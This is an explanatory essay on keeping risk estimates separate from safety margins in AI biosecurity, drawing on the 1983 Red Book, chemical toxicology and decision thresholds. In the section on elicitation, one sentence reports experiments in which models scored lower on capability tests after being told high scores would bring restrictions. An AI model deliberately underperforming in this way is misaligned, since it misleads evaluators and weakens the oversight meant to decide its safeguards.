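# Separating Risk Estimates from Safety Margins in AI Biosecurity

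## Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

AI biosecurity addresses the risk that an AI system might make it easier for someone to carry out a biological attack. The work has two parts. *Risk assessment* means estimating how likely a harm is and how large it would be. *Risk management* means deciding what to do about the risk, weighing the harm against costs and other things people value. Different people often do the two jobs, and those who manage the risk usually know the assessment only through a written report.

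Suppose a company has trained a new language model, and a team of testers reports that "the model may help a novice take steps towards a biological weapon". An executive must decide whether to release the model with ordinary filters, release it with strict filters that will also turn away many legitimate biologists, or hold it back. She cannot tell what the testers meant by "may". Perhaps they saw that the model clearly helped and wrote "may" out of professional habit. Or perhaps they saw very little, could not rule out more, and chose the stronger wording to be safe. In the second case, the sentence already includes some caution, but she does not know how much. If she adds an allowance of her own, she allows for the same uncertainty twice, an error called *double counting*. If she adds none because she wrongly assumes the testers included one, her decision does not account for the uncertainty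 at all.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), preliminary tests suggested that AI systems could soon help people develop biological weapons, though the evidence was still "limited and contested". Developers nevertheless put additional safeguards on their most capable models. That may well have been the right decision, but outsiders cannot tell from the safeguards alone how much caution was already built into the test results.

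### The Red Book

Regulators of toxic chemicals met this difficulty decades earlier. In the 1970s, public alarm about cancer-causing substances led to new US government programmes to control them, and scientists, industry and public-interest groups fought over the resulting decisions on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation and asbestos. At the direction of Congress, the Food and Drug Administration commissioned a study of how agencies assessed such risks from the National Research Council, the advisory arm of the US National Academies. The council appointed a committee of fourteen, chaired by Reuel Stallones of the University of Texas School of Public Health. Its report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), is known in the field as the Red Book.

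The National Academies committee thought the underlying problem was a shortage of knowledge. Scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans. Some 1,500 substances had reportedly caused cancer in animal tests, not all of them well designed, and researchers had tested only about 7,000 of the more than five million known substances. Assessors had to fill the gaps by inference, and critics suspected that an agency's plans for a chemical were influencing its scientists' conclusions. Congress therefore asked the committee whether agencies should separate the people who assess risks from the people who make policy, whether a single organisation should assess risks for every agency, and whether all the agencies could follow the same guidelines.

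Before answering, the committee had to fix its terms, because no standard definitions existed. It divided risk assessment into four steps.

1. *Hazard identification* asks whether exposure to a substance can increase the incidence of some health condition. Good human data are rare, so in practice the question often becomes whether the substance causes tumours in rats or mice.
2. *Dose-response assessment* asks how the incidence changes with the dose. This usually means extrapolating twice, from animals to humans and from the high doses in the experiment to the much lower ones that people meet.
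3. *Exposure assessment* asks who comes into contact with the substance, how much of it, how often and for how long. The same solvent is one thing outdoors and another in a small, badly ventilated room.
4. *Risk characterization* combines the second and third steps into an estimate of how many people will fall ill under given conditions, and describes the uncertainties that have piled up on the way.

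These steps carry over to AI and biology only roughly. Hazard identification means finding out whether a model gives any real help. Exposure is, more or less, how many people with bad intentions can get access to it. Dose-response has no good counterpart, since nobody can hand out measured doses of a model and count the attacks that follow. The closest substitute is a trial that measures *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such "uplift studies" among its priorities for biological and chemical security.

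The committee used the term "risk management" for what follows a risk assessment, when an agency compares the possible regulatory actions and chooses one. The agency bases its choice on the assessment and on engineering, economic, social and political information. The committee wrote that this choice "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" about which risks are acceptable and which costs are reasonable.

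The term "risk management" has since broadened. In the standards that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws on, it covers the whole process, from planning and identification through analysis and evaluation to mitigation, so assessment is part of management. The narrower 1983 sense is more useful for finding the stage at which someone added caution.

The first of the National Academies committee's ten recommendations was that agencies should maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. Both activities involve policy judgments. The committee distinguished the scientific findings and policy judgments in an assessment from the political, economic and technical considerations that go into designing and choosing a regulation.

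### Two kinds of policy

The Red Book concludes that risk assessment cannot be completely free of policy, and it explains why in some detail. People often summarise it, wrongly, as "science first, politics afterwards".

A risk assessor must make many choices that the data can't settle. The National Research Council committee counted 25 such choices in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment. For example, the assessor must decide whether a benign tumour counts as much as a malignant one, whether to use only the more sensitive species when two react differently, and whether to follow the best-fitting curve or an upper confidence limit. Often several options are scientifically respectable, and they can lead to very different estimates. The committee cites a case in which scientists used three mathematical models to estimate the dose of a nitrosamine, a type of carcinogen, that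 would give cancer to one rat in a million. Two models gave 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion and the third gave 2.7, so the choice of model changed the estimate by a factor of up to 90. The method of converting animal doses to human ones could by itself change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35.

When science does not settle which assumption to use, an assessor might choose a *conservative assumption*, one picked because it gives a higher estimate of risk than the most credible assumption would. The committee saw that an assessor who wanted to err on the side of protecting the public could do this at every open point in the assessment, and might not notice. A scientist's preference for one set of data over another can mix fact, experience and personal values in a way that is hard to separate afterwards. An official may then see a decision about how protective to be where the scientist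 sees a technical judgment.

The committee called choices of this sort *risk assessment policy*. An example is a rule that assessors will count benign tumours for every chemical. Risk management policy concerns what to do about a particular substance, such as treating one chemical leniently because an industry depends on it. The committee insisted that risk management policy should not control risk assessment policy. If assessors make cautious choices for the substances their agency wants to restrict and relaxed ones for those it wants to leave alone, their assessment is really a decision about what to restrict. The committee thought that even the appearance of this would make the assessment lose its credibility.

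The same distinction between assessment policy and management policy applies to AI testing. If a laboratory decides that its testers will always work with a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, that is assessment policy. It raises the measured risk, applies to every model, and is available for anyone to read beforehand. If a manager asks the testers to soften one result because a competitor launches next week, the manager is bringing management policy into the assessment, where it does not belong. Philosophers have questioned whether the distinction holds in every case.

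### What the committee recommended instead of a new agency

Reformers in industry and Congress wanted to move risk assessment from the regulatory agencies to a separate body. The National Academies committee rejected the idea. It had surveyed a number of agencies and found no clear evidence that policy-makers interfered less when they were more separate from the assessors. It also expected a separate body to make necessary communication harder. Assessors need to know which policies are under consideration so they can estimate exposure under each one, and decision-makers need to hear from assessors how good the evidence is and how much the result depends on the assumptions. The committee thought a separate body would probably be slower as well.

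The committee proposed changes in procedure instead of reorganisation. It recommended that an agency prepare a detailed written assessment before deciding whether to regulate, and make it public. The assessors should explain in it which inferences they drew and why, and acknowledge the gaps. Independent scientists should review the assessment before any major decision, including a decision not to regulate. Their verdict would not bind the agency. The committee thought much of the benefit would come before the review began, since people write more carefully when they expect a capable critic.

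The third proposal was uniform *inference guidelines*, which state in advance which option assessors will choose when the data do not settle a question. A guideline might, for example, name the mathematical model for extrapolating to low doses. The agency would make each such choice once, in public, before knowing which chemicals it would favor. Otherwise, assessors choose afresh for each substance, and outsiders cannot tell whether they choose consistently.

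The committee wanted each guideline to set a *default option*. Assessors would use it unless specific scientific evidence supported another, and they would have to justify any departure. A permanent board of experts would draft the guidelines and discard options that had no scientific support. If several options remained, the government would choose the default, because the choice was partly a matter of policy. Some committee members wanted the board to name the best-supported option even when scientists had reached no general agreement. Others objected that scientists would then be recommending policy based on their subjective judgments.

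Some people objected that agencies work under different laws and so need different assessments. The committee replied that this mistook the purpose of guidelines. Two agencies could use the same assessment of a chemical and regulate it differently, because each would apply its own legal standard afterwards. This matters for the executive faced with the ambiguous "may". If the assessment she receives contains no undeclared allowance, she and a regulator who weighs the trade-offs differently can start from the same estimate, and each can then be as cautious as they like.

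Still, the committee did not think one style of assessment would suit every use. An agency deciding which chemicals to test first can reasonably fill the gaps with worst-case assumptions, because the aim is to direct research to the most serious gaps. The same assumptions may be inappropriate when the agency is choosing controls, particularly if it has to avoid undue strain on the economy. A cautious estimate that suits one purpose can therefore mislead people who use it for another, which becomes a problem when others cite the estimate without explaining its purpose.

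D. Warner North, who had sat on the 1983 committee, complained in a talk published in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that agencies often used simple screening procedures even for major regulatory decisions, and rarely used their freedom to replace a default with better science. He also thought one could argue that agencies had gone too far in separating assessors from managers, since the committee had asked only for a conceptual distinction. A year later, the Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), by another committee, supplemented the four steps with a less linear, more interactive approach built around problems that recur at every stage, such as uncertainty. The original scheme remained in use. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, wrote in its history of the subject that it had built the Red Book's principles into its practice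 "to this day".

### Which middle, and how far above it

The committee left open whether assessors should report best estimates or upper limits. The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser were among those who later called for central estimates. To follow that argument, a reader needs to know how far apart a best estimate and an upper limit can be.

In a hypothetical case, evaluators have studied how much a model helps novices with a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. They are unsure how much it helps, so they assign probabilities to five possibilities.

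| Extra successes per 1,000 novices | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 40 | 10% |

The most likely value is 0. The *median*, the value that splits the probability in half, is 1. The *mean*, or *expected value*, is the average of the values weighted by their probabilities, which is 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 1 + 4 = 6. An *upper bound* is a value that the true one probably does not exceed. A common choice is the 95th percentile, which here is 40.

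All of these numbers are correct summaries of the same table. The first three are all *central estimates*, figures from the middle of the plausible range, so "our central estimate" is ambiguous unless the writer says which one it is. Someone who reports the mean, 6, is not being more cautious than a colleague who reports 1. The mean is higher because it gives weight to the small chance of a very high value, and two thirds of it comes from the bottom row. "Upper bound" is also ambiguous without a percentile, since the 90th percentile in this table is 10 and the 95th is 40.

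A *safety margin* is a deliberate allowance added to the best estimate to guard against error. If the executive's best estimate is 6 and she chooses safeguards adequate for 12, the difference is her margin. A *bias correction* can look the same on paper, but its purpose is to move the estimate closer to the truth when the method is known to err in one direction.

AI testing gives a standard example. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, for instance by prompting it skilfully, giving it tools and allowing it several attempts. If they do too little, the model looks weaker than it is. Sometimes the model's own behaviour adds to the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would bring restrictions. Suppose the trial with novices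 had produced an average of 3 extra successes per 1,000, and the evaluators had good evidence from earlier models that practised users get about twice as much help as their trials detect. Doubling the 3 to 6 is a bias correction, which even an assessor who cared only about accuracy would make. Doubling again to 12, in case something else has gone wrong, is a safety margin.

Both steps multiply by two, so a reader who sees only the 12 cannot tell how much of it is correction and how much is caution. If she removes both factors as excess caution, she ends up at 3, which is too low. If she takes the 12 for a best estimate, she may well double it again for safety. Correction and caution are harder to separate when the evidence for a bias is weak, as when evaluators suspect that their tests miss something but have no idea how much. Evaluators in that position can at least report the 3, and then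 each factor with the reason for it.

### Who assesses and who decides

In AI biosecurity four kinds of actor handle these numbers.

*Evaluators* design and run the tests and write up the results. They may work for an AI company, an outside contractor or a non-profit group. Their job is to assess risk, but they also make many policy choices of the first kind, such as which task stands in for the dangerous one, who counts as a novice and when to stop eliciting capabilities.

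*Developers* are the companies that train AI models and decide whether to release them. Several have published *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. For OpenAI's "High capability" level, these include tighter security and protections against misuse before a model is released to the public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. A developer is managing risk when it sets a threshold and assessing risk when it judges whether a model has reached that threshold.

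*AI safety institutes*, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced models and advise on them. They generally cannot block a release themselves, so their caution affects the decision through what they write and whom they persuade.

*Regulators and legislators* make rules that bind the others, but they are furthest from the experiments. By the time a result reaches them, several well-meaning people may each have rounded up the risk.

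One organisation often fills more than one of these roles. A developer may test its own model, judge whether the result crosses a threshold it set itself, and then decide whether to release the model. The agencies of 1983 also assessed the chemicals they regulated. The committee accepted this, but it was relying on public written assessments, outside reviewers and defaults fixed in advance. A company that tests its own models can adopt all three. If it does not, its testers and executives can each add a safety margin without the other knowing.

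## How one uncertainty gets two safety margins

A hidden safety margin matters because it can change a decision. Showing how requires a decision rule, and weather forecasters have used a simple one for decades. They compare the chance of a storm with the cost of preparing for it and the loss that preparation would prevent. The same reasoning applies to safeguards against an AI-assisted biological attack.

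### When safeguards are worth their cost

Suppose safeguards cost an amount C each year, whether or not anyone attempts an attack. If an attack does come, the safeguards avert a loss of A. Write p for the probability of an attack that year. Without safeguards, the expected loss is p × A. With them, society pays C and avoids that loss. Safeguards are therefore worth having when pA is greater than C, or

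p > C/A.

The ratio C/A is the threshold probability, p\*. A is only the damage that the safeguards avert. If an attack would cause $20 billion in damage and the safeguards would stop half of all attacks, A is $10 billion. With C at $20 million, p\* is 0.2%.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the decision-maker has to choose which estimate to use. This rule requires the mean. If p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.5%, the expected loss is $30 million, the same as if she knew p was 0.3%.

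Roulston and Smith (2004) applied the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Six villagers who spend an hour running up the hill lose about $60 of work, and a wolf that takes three sheep costs them $600. The threshold is $60/$600, or about 10%, so the boy should cry out whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is higher than that. Up to nine in ten of his cries could then be false alarms, and he would still be serving the village well.

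### Where the cost of a missed attack belongs

People who want to err on the side of caution often argue that missing an attack is far worse than taking needless precautions. They are right, but the threshold already reflects this. Needless safeguards waste C, which is $20 million. Going without safeguards in a year when an attack comes costs A minus the C that was saved, or $9.98 billion, which is 499 times as much. The two expected costs balance when

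(1 − p) × C = p × (A − C),

and solving for p gives C/A again. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 50%. It is 0.2% only because a miss is so much more expensive. Someone who follows the rule will pay for safeguards even when she is 99.7% sure that no attack is coming.

Suppose an assessor believes the probability is 0.1% but reports 0.3% because an attack would be so terrible. He has included the attack's severity in p, although A already accounts for it. The decision-maker then spends $20 million on safeguards that, by the assessor's own best estimate, avert an expected loss of only $10 million.

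*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) answers a version of this argument. Some people wanted regulators to overstate cancer risks because cancer is a dreadful way to die. The paper compares this to choosing between two reading programmes, one better for weak students and the other better for average students. A school that cares more about weak students should give their gains more weight, rather than overstate how well the first programme works.

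They gave the same answer to people who think a thousand deaths in one disaster are worse than a thousand separate deaths. They doubted this, but thought that even if it were true, it would not justify inflating the probability. In the decision rule, such views belong in A, where others can see and dispute them. A policymaker who thinks a deliberate epidemic is twice as bad as its cost in dollars can set A at $20 billion, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%.

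### Three cautious people

In this invented example, C is again $20 million a year and A is $10 billion, so p\* is 0.2%.

An assessor describes his uncertainty about p with a *lognormal distribution*, a curve with most of its probability at low values and a long tail of high ones. Its 95th percentile is 10 times its median, which for a lognormal distribution means that the mean is about 2.66 times the median and the 95th percentile is about 3.75 times the mean. To be safe, the assessor reports only the 95th percentile, without labeling it as such.

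An AI safety institute multiplies his figure by 3, in case he has underestimated the probability. The policymaker who receives the result does not know about either allowance. She thinks a missed attack would be catastrophic, so she divides her threshold by 3 and decides to act at 0.067%.

| Margins so far | Mean probability at which action starts | Averted loss that would justify acting there |
|---|---|---|
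| None | 0.2% | $10 billion |
| Assessor reports the 95th percentile | 0.053% | $38 billion |
| Institute also multiplies by 3 | 0.018% | $113 billion |
| Policymaker also divides the threshold by 3 | 0.006% | $340 billion |

The three margins combine to a factor of about 34. The policymaker acts as if the safeguards would avert a loss of about $340 billion, although everyone involved would have put that loss at $10 billion. At the threshold where the policymaker now acts, spending $20 million reduces expected loss by about $600,000.

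Suppose the assessor's median is 0.01%. His mean is then about 0.027%, so the expected loss is $2.7 million a year, far less than the safeguards cost. But the policymaker receives a figure of 0.3%, more than four times her threshold for acting, so she does not see the decision as a close call.

Perhaps $340 billion is a better estimate of the damage than $10 billion. If the policymaker believes that, she should use $340 billion in the rule and defend it. In the example, though, nobody chose that figure or could have defended it.

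### Safety factors as rules for deciding

Careful people multiply by 3 or 10 because a safety factor saves them from working out the whole decision. Clausen and Cantwell's *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* begins with the advice to drive at least three seconds behind the car in front. This advice already combines facts about reaction times and brakes with a judgment about how much a quick journey is worth compared with the risk of a crash, so the driver can count to three instead of weighing these things herself.

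Clausen and Cantwell call such rules *decision methods*, procedures that people can follow, and contrast them with *criteria of rightness*, which determine whether a decision was good. Expected value can be the criterion even when nobody has the time or data to calculate it, and a well-chosen safety factor may lead to much the same decisions.

A safety factor contains both beliefs and values. In one common method for designing buildings, engineers multiply the load by one factor, divide the strength of the material by another, and check that the strength still exceeds the load. They often start from a high figure for the load, such as its 95th percentile, and a low figure for the strength. Some factors allow for errors in measurement or in the model, and others depend on how many people will be in or near the building. The calculation thus includes several margins and a judgment about the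 value of lives. This can work well if the people who write the building code choose the starting figures and the factors together.

The arrangement is riskier when separate organisations choose the parts. Clausen and Cantwell doubt that anyone can always sort safety factors into risk assessment and risk management. If someone multiplies several factors into one that leads straight from a laboratory result to a decision, the combined factor belongs to neither. An institute that applies such a factor to a figure that already includes caution may unknowingly repeat someone else's beliefs and values.

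### Margins for different uncertainties

Adding two margins is not double counting if they cover different uncertainties. Suppose the assessor's range covers only how much a model would help a person who attempts an attack, and the assessor has assumed a fixed number of attempts. An institute that knows something about the number of attempts can reasonably add a margin for the uncertainty in that number. Adding a safety margin on top of a bias correction is not double counting either, because the correction adjusts for a known error and does not cover the remaining uncertainty.

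Even legitimate margins should not simply be multiplied together. Suppose the risk is the product of two uncertain quantities, each lognormal, with a 95th percentile 10 times its median. Multiplying the two 95th percentiles gives 100 times the median risk, but if the quantities are independent, both are unlikely to be that high at once.

For independent lognormal quantities, the correct way to combine the factors is to take the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms. Two factors of 10 each have a base-10 logarithm of 1, so the result is the square root of 2, about 1.41, and the combined factor is 10 to the power 1.41, about 26. The 95th percentile of the risk is therefore about 26 times its median, and the figure of 100 is close to the 99th percentile. If the factors are 10 and 3, the combined factor is about 13 instead of 30, and nearly all of it comes from the larger uncertainty.

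*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) explains that multiplying upper percentiles of several independent quantities generally gives a higher percentile than the assessor meant to use. *Implications of Risk Assessment Procedures for Health and Safety Policy* (Lichtenberg, 1990) had earlier called this "creeping conservatism" and pointed out that when assessors add detail to make a model more accurate, they also inflate its answer further if they use a cautious value for every new quantity.

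Lichtenberg overstated the combined confidence level. For two quantities at their 95th percentiles, he put the confidence level of their product at 99.75%, because the chance that both exceed their limits is 0.25%. But the product can also exceed the combined limit when one quantity is far above its own limit and the other is below. For two equally uncertain lognormal quantities, the correct level is about 99%.

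In toxicology, Gaylor and Kodell (2000) proposed a "Rule of 3s" in *Percentiles of the Product of Uncertainty Factors for Establishing Probabilistic Reference Doses*, using data that included how animals differ from humans and how humans differ from one another. An assessor divides the dose by 33 for one such uncertainty, about 100 for two, 300 for three and 900 for four, so each further uncertainty multiplies the total by about 3. Applying a separate factor of 10 for each of four uncertainties would divide the dose by 10,000.

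This assumes that the quantities are independent. In AI testing they may not be, since a model that is helpful with one part of a task is probably helpful with others. If two lognormal quantities always rise and fall together, the right factor is 100. Two factors of 10 should therefore combine to 10 if they cover the same uncertainty, about 26 if they cover two independent ones, and up to 100 if they cover two correlated ones.

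To avoid the problem, Lichtenberg recommended calculating the uncertainty in the final estimate and applying a single confidence limit to it. The calculation is simpler for an assessor who reports only means, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means.

### Discounting a figure that nobody inflated

Hidden margins can also lead to too little protection. Suppose a different assessor reports a mean of 0.3%. The policymaker has learned that assessors report 95th percentiles, so she divides the figure by 3.75 and gets 0.08%. That is below 0.2%, so she decides against safeguards that would have cost $20 million and averted an expected loss of $30 million.

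Nichols and Zeckhauser expected officials to distrust inflated estimates, and Roulston and Smith worked out how such distrust affects warnings. In their model, people are less likely to act on a warning the more false alarms they have had. The simplest version spreads forecast probabilities evenly from 0 to 100% and assumes that the share of people who respond equals the lowest probability at which forecasters issue warnings. When protection costs almost nothing, forecasters should warn at almost any probability if everyone heeds them, but with these distrustful users they should wait until the probability reaches about 58%. That is close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather.

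That result depends on an assumed response, and Roulston and Smith acknowledged that how people actually respond is poorly understood. Raising the warning threshold also helped much less, cutting costs by under 5%, when likely events were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms. Biological attacks are presumably rarer still. But their advice to forecasters does not depend on these details. Forecasters who report a probability can give their best estimate and let users account for the cost of protection and their own tolerance for false alarms, both of which forecasters would have to guess if they issued only a warning.

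Officials can also rely on a safety margin that doesn't exist. Toxicologists traditionally take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by 100 to get a safe dose for humans. Many people regard this factor of 100 as a worst-case allowance. The European Commission's scientific committees went further and treated this caution as a reason to think that mixtures of chemicals, each at its safe dose, were unlikely to do harm.

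In *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) traced the origin of the factor of 100. The toxicologists who first proposed it meant it to cover the combined effects of chemicals in food. But by the early 1980s, experts had split it into a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans and another 10 for differences among humans, which left nothing for mixtures. A. G. Renwick, who later subdivided the tens further, considered them adequate rather than worst-case. Martin and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell whether the factors are too large or too small.

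A safety factor of 10 can be too small. In a fictional example from Clausen and Cantwell, rats tolerate a dose of 4 milligrams per kilogram, and dividing by 10 gives a supposedly safe human dose of 0.4. But the rat figure is uncertain, and humans might be up to 13 times as sensitive as rats. With both uncertainties included, the highest harmless dose for humans could be as low as about 0.15.

### Name the uncertainty

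A reviewer can find double counting by listing the uncertainty each margin covers, then asking, for each uncertainty, which margins would become unnecessary if it were resolved. If two would, they cover the same uncertainty.

In the invented example, the assessor would write "I don't know exactly how likely an attack is." The institute would write "The assessor may be wrong about how likely an attack is." Neither margin would be needed if the probability were known exactly, so the two allow for the same uncertainty twice. The policymaker would write "A missed attack would be a catastrophe", but A already includes that harm.

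The institute's margin could have passed if its stated reason had been that the assessor tested the model without tools that people will probably attach to it after release. Better knowledge of those tools would then remove the institute's margin and leave the assessor's in place. If the institute had evidence of how much the tools usually help, it should treat that amount as a bias correction, not as part of its margin.

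The test works only if the descriptions are specific, since "just to be safe" could describe every margin in the example. US chemical regulation offers a better model. According to a document from FEMA, the US disaster-response agency, the EPA typically applies a factor of 10 or 3 for each relevant type of uncertainty, such as relying on a study that covered less than a lifetime of exposure. The combined factor ranges from 10 to 3,000. Multiplying the factors is crude, for the reasons above, but readers can at least see what each one is for.

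The EPA still risked double-counting when Congress required an extra tenfold safety factor for pesticides to protect infants and children. Toxicologists already used factors to allow for incomplete data about a chemical, which was also one of the reasons for the new factor. EPA's draft policy, *Determination of the Appropriate FQPA Safety Factor(s)* (1999), had a section on "The Problem of Double-Counting" and another on what the new factor was additional to. In related guidance, EPA acknowledged a large overlap between the old and new factors and introduced separate terms for the part of the children's factor that its assessors would have applied anyway and the part that was new. It thought the two parts were fairly easy to separate when assessors had chosen a factor for a particular chemical.

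### Reasons for a margin above the expected value

Even if the assessor reports an honest mean and the policymaker has chosen A carefully, the policymaker may want to act at a probability below C/A.

One reason is that some harms cannot be undone, and she may soon know more. The rule treats each year's decision separately, which is a mistake if this year's choice removes later options. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the file of numbers that lets anyone run it. Published weights can't be recalled. Keeping them private costs $20 million a year and prevents the same $10 billion loss. There is a 90% chance that publishing would create a 0.05% annual probability of an attack, and a 10% chance that it would create a 1% annual probability. The mean is 0.145%, which is below the 0.2% threshold. Over ten years, publishing means an expected loss of $145 million,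 while keeping the weights private costs $200 million, so the company should apparently publish.

But suppose the company will learn the true probability from a study within a year. It can keep the weights private for that year at a cost of $20 million. Over the other nine years, if the probability is low, it publishes and faces an expected loss of $45 million. If the probability is high, it keeps the weights private at a cost of $180 million. The expected total cost of waiting is $78.5 million, which is much cheaper than publishing now, even though the mean probability is below the threshold.

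This argument holds only if release is irreversible and the company would learn something by waiting. If the company could withdraw the model after a year, publishing first would cost $73 million and be better than waiting. If no study is under way, waiting a year gains nothing. So a margin for irreversible harm should come with a plan for learning more, and perhaps a date. Overstating the probability can work against such a plan. Lichtenberg showed that if regulators treat rare high pesticide residues as normal, a ban looks better than it should compared with monitoring, which might find the few dangerous cases more cheaply.

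Critics point out that caution can cause irreversible harm too. Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* distinguishes weak forms of the precautionary principle, which concern serious or irreversible damage, from a strong form that drops this limit and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle "offers no guidance at all". If withholding a biological model delays a treatment, the deaths in the meantime are irreversible too. A policymaker who wants a margin because harm is irreversible therefore has to consider the irreversible harms of withholding the model as well as those of releasing it.

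A different reason is *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of not knowing the probability. Someone might accept a known 0.15% risk but refuse one that could be between 0.05% and 0.5%. Clausen and Cantwell summarise a rule for such cases by the philosopher Isaac Levi. The decision-maker keeps every option that is best for at least one probability she considers possible, then picks the one whose worst expected result is least bad. If the range is 0.05% to 0.5%, the expected loss without safeguards is $5 million to $50 million, and safeguards cost $20 million. Each option is best somewhere in that range, so she keeps both. The worst expected loss is $50 million without safeguards and $20 million with them, so she chooses the safeguards.

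Levi's rule already includes caution, and it works as intended only if the range reflects the assessor's actual uncertainty. Suppose the real range runs from 0.05% to 0.15%. Safeguards then cost more than the expected loss at every point in the range, so she should not buy them. If the assessor triples the top of the range to 0.45% to be safe, then under the same rule she should buy them.

Critics think ambiguity aversion leads people to choose greater risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser asked readers to choose between two chemicals. Chemical A carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The overall risk from B is 1 in 20,000, half the risk from A, yet many people would feel safer with A. Nichols and Zeckhauser were replying to an argument from risk aversion, but their example also applies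 to someone who avoids B because its risk is uncertain. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) similarly argued that the US Food and Drug Administration worries far more about approving a harmful drug than about keeping a good one from patients, partly because it wants to avoid blame.

This criticism is persuasive when someone can put sensible probabilities on the possibilities, as with the two chemicals, but weaker when nobody can. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) argued that engineers build in safety partly to cope with hazards that have no meaningful probability. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) concluded that probability calculations are good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but that safety factors are also needed for dangers the calculations can't include. A policymaker could reasonably keep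 a margin for kinds of misuse that no one has thought of. But there is no evidence from which to calculate its size, and an assessor, an institute and a legislator could each add a margin for the same unknown.

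## Which number an assessor should report

A policymaker can set a sensible safety margin only if she knows how much caution the assessor's number already contains. In 1986 most senior officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency knew that its cancer risk estimates were meant to be upper bounds. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, far fewer realised how many cautious choices went into each estimate, or how large the combined effect could be. The EPA had just issued guidelines telling its cancer assessors to seek a "plausible upper bound", a figure that the true risk would almost certainly not exceed. Officials usually saw only that figure, without the range of plausible estimates or the most likely one, although the agency's assessors admitted that the plausible lower bound was usually zero.

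Nichols and Zeckhauser attacked this practice in *The Perils of Prudence*, arguing that assessors should report the expected value of a risk and leave officials to decide how much to spend on reducing it. Adam Finkel, an environmental health specialist, defended much of what they criticised. Both sides were writing about cancer, but their arguments apply to anyone who must summarise an uncertain risk in one number, including people who test AI models.

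### How upper bounds distort priorities

An EPA assessor first estimated how much of a chemical escaped into the environment, then how much of it reached people, and finally the cancer risk per unit of exposure. At each stage, the assessor could choose a high value. The agency often assumed that plants ran at full capacity, though few did. Its "maximum individual risk" was the risk to someone who spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It converted animal doses to human ones by body surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about 13-fold for mouse data and six-fold for rat data.

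Most of these choices look sensible one at a time, but their effects multiply. Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that if a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor uses twice the expected value of each, the result is 32 times the expected risk. They also cited a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which analysts considered only two options for each of three assumptions and got estimates that differed by a factor of up to 35,000. Nobody knew which combination was best, but standard procedure would have taken the highest option for each assumption.

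The bigger problem with overstating risks is that the amount of overstatement varies, which can mislead officials about which risks are largest. If assessors overstated every risk by a factor of 32, the ranking would still be correct. But suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, and assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are rival pesticides and the regulator bans B, farmers switch to the more dangerous one. Applying the same rule to every chemical doesn't prevent this. When assessors always use the most sensitive species, for example, a chemical tested on many species tends to look worse than one tested on few. Similarly, if AI evaluators reported only each model's most alarming result, the model with the most tests would tend to look the most dangerous.

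Nichols and Zeckhauser's main example was the EPA's 1985 decision to tighten the limit on lead in gasoline. The agency expected the change to spare 150,000 children potentially hazardous blood lead levels, and possibly to prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics objected that gasoline with less lead would probably contain more benzene, which causes cancer.

The agency had estimated the two risks very differently. For benzene, it took data on workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million and extrapolated in a straight line to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower. It then applied the result to the whole US population. For lead, it counted only harms that researchers had found at or near current exposures. Its estimate of adult deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data came from them. If the agency had treated lead as it treated benzene,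 its lead estimates would have been many times higher.

The mismatch did not change the decision. Even the inflated benzene estimate came to fewer than four cancers a year from service stations, and further analysis suggested that cutting lead would reduce benzene emissions overall. The case therefore shows only how a distortion could arise. For evidence of actual distortion, Nichols and Zeckhauser relied on a review by John Morrall, who found that regulations against cancer tended to cost much more per life saved than safety regulations did.

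### When caution protects people

Chris Whipple (1986), in *Dealing With Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, argued that choosing assumptions that lead to high risk estimates usually does not protect health. It does if a regulator has only one risk to consider, because a higher estimate brings a stricter standard. But agencies have limited money and attention. Whipple argued that if society spends only a fixed amount on safety, money spent on an exaggerated risk is unavailable for a more serious one. He added that mean estimates would minimise the social cost of errors.

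Whipple took the case for caution from Talbot Page, who had argued in 1978 that missing a real environmental hazard is usually far worse than controlling a harmless substance. Page concluded that regulators should sometimes act when there is only a reasonable doubt about safety. Whipple agreed for food colourings and some aerosol propellants, which people can easily give up or replace. But he thought caution protects people as a general policy only if missing a hazard is far worse than a false alarm, the agency is not short of resources, and removing the hazard does not create significant new risks.

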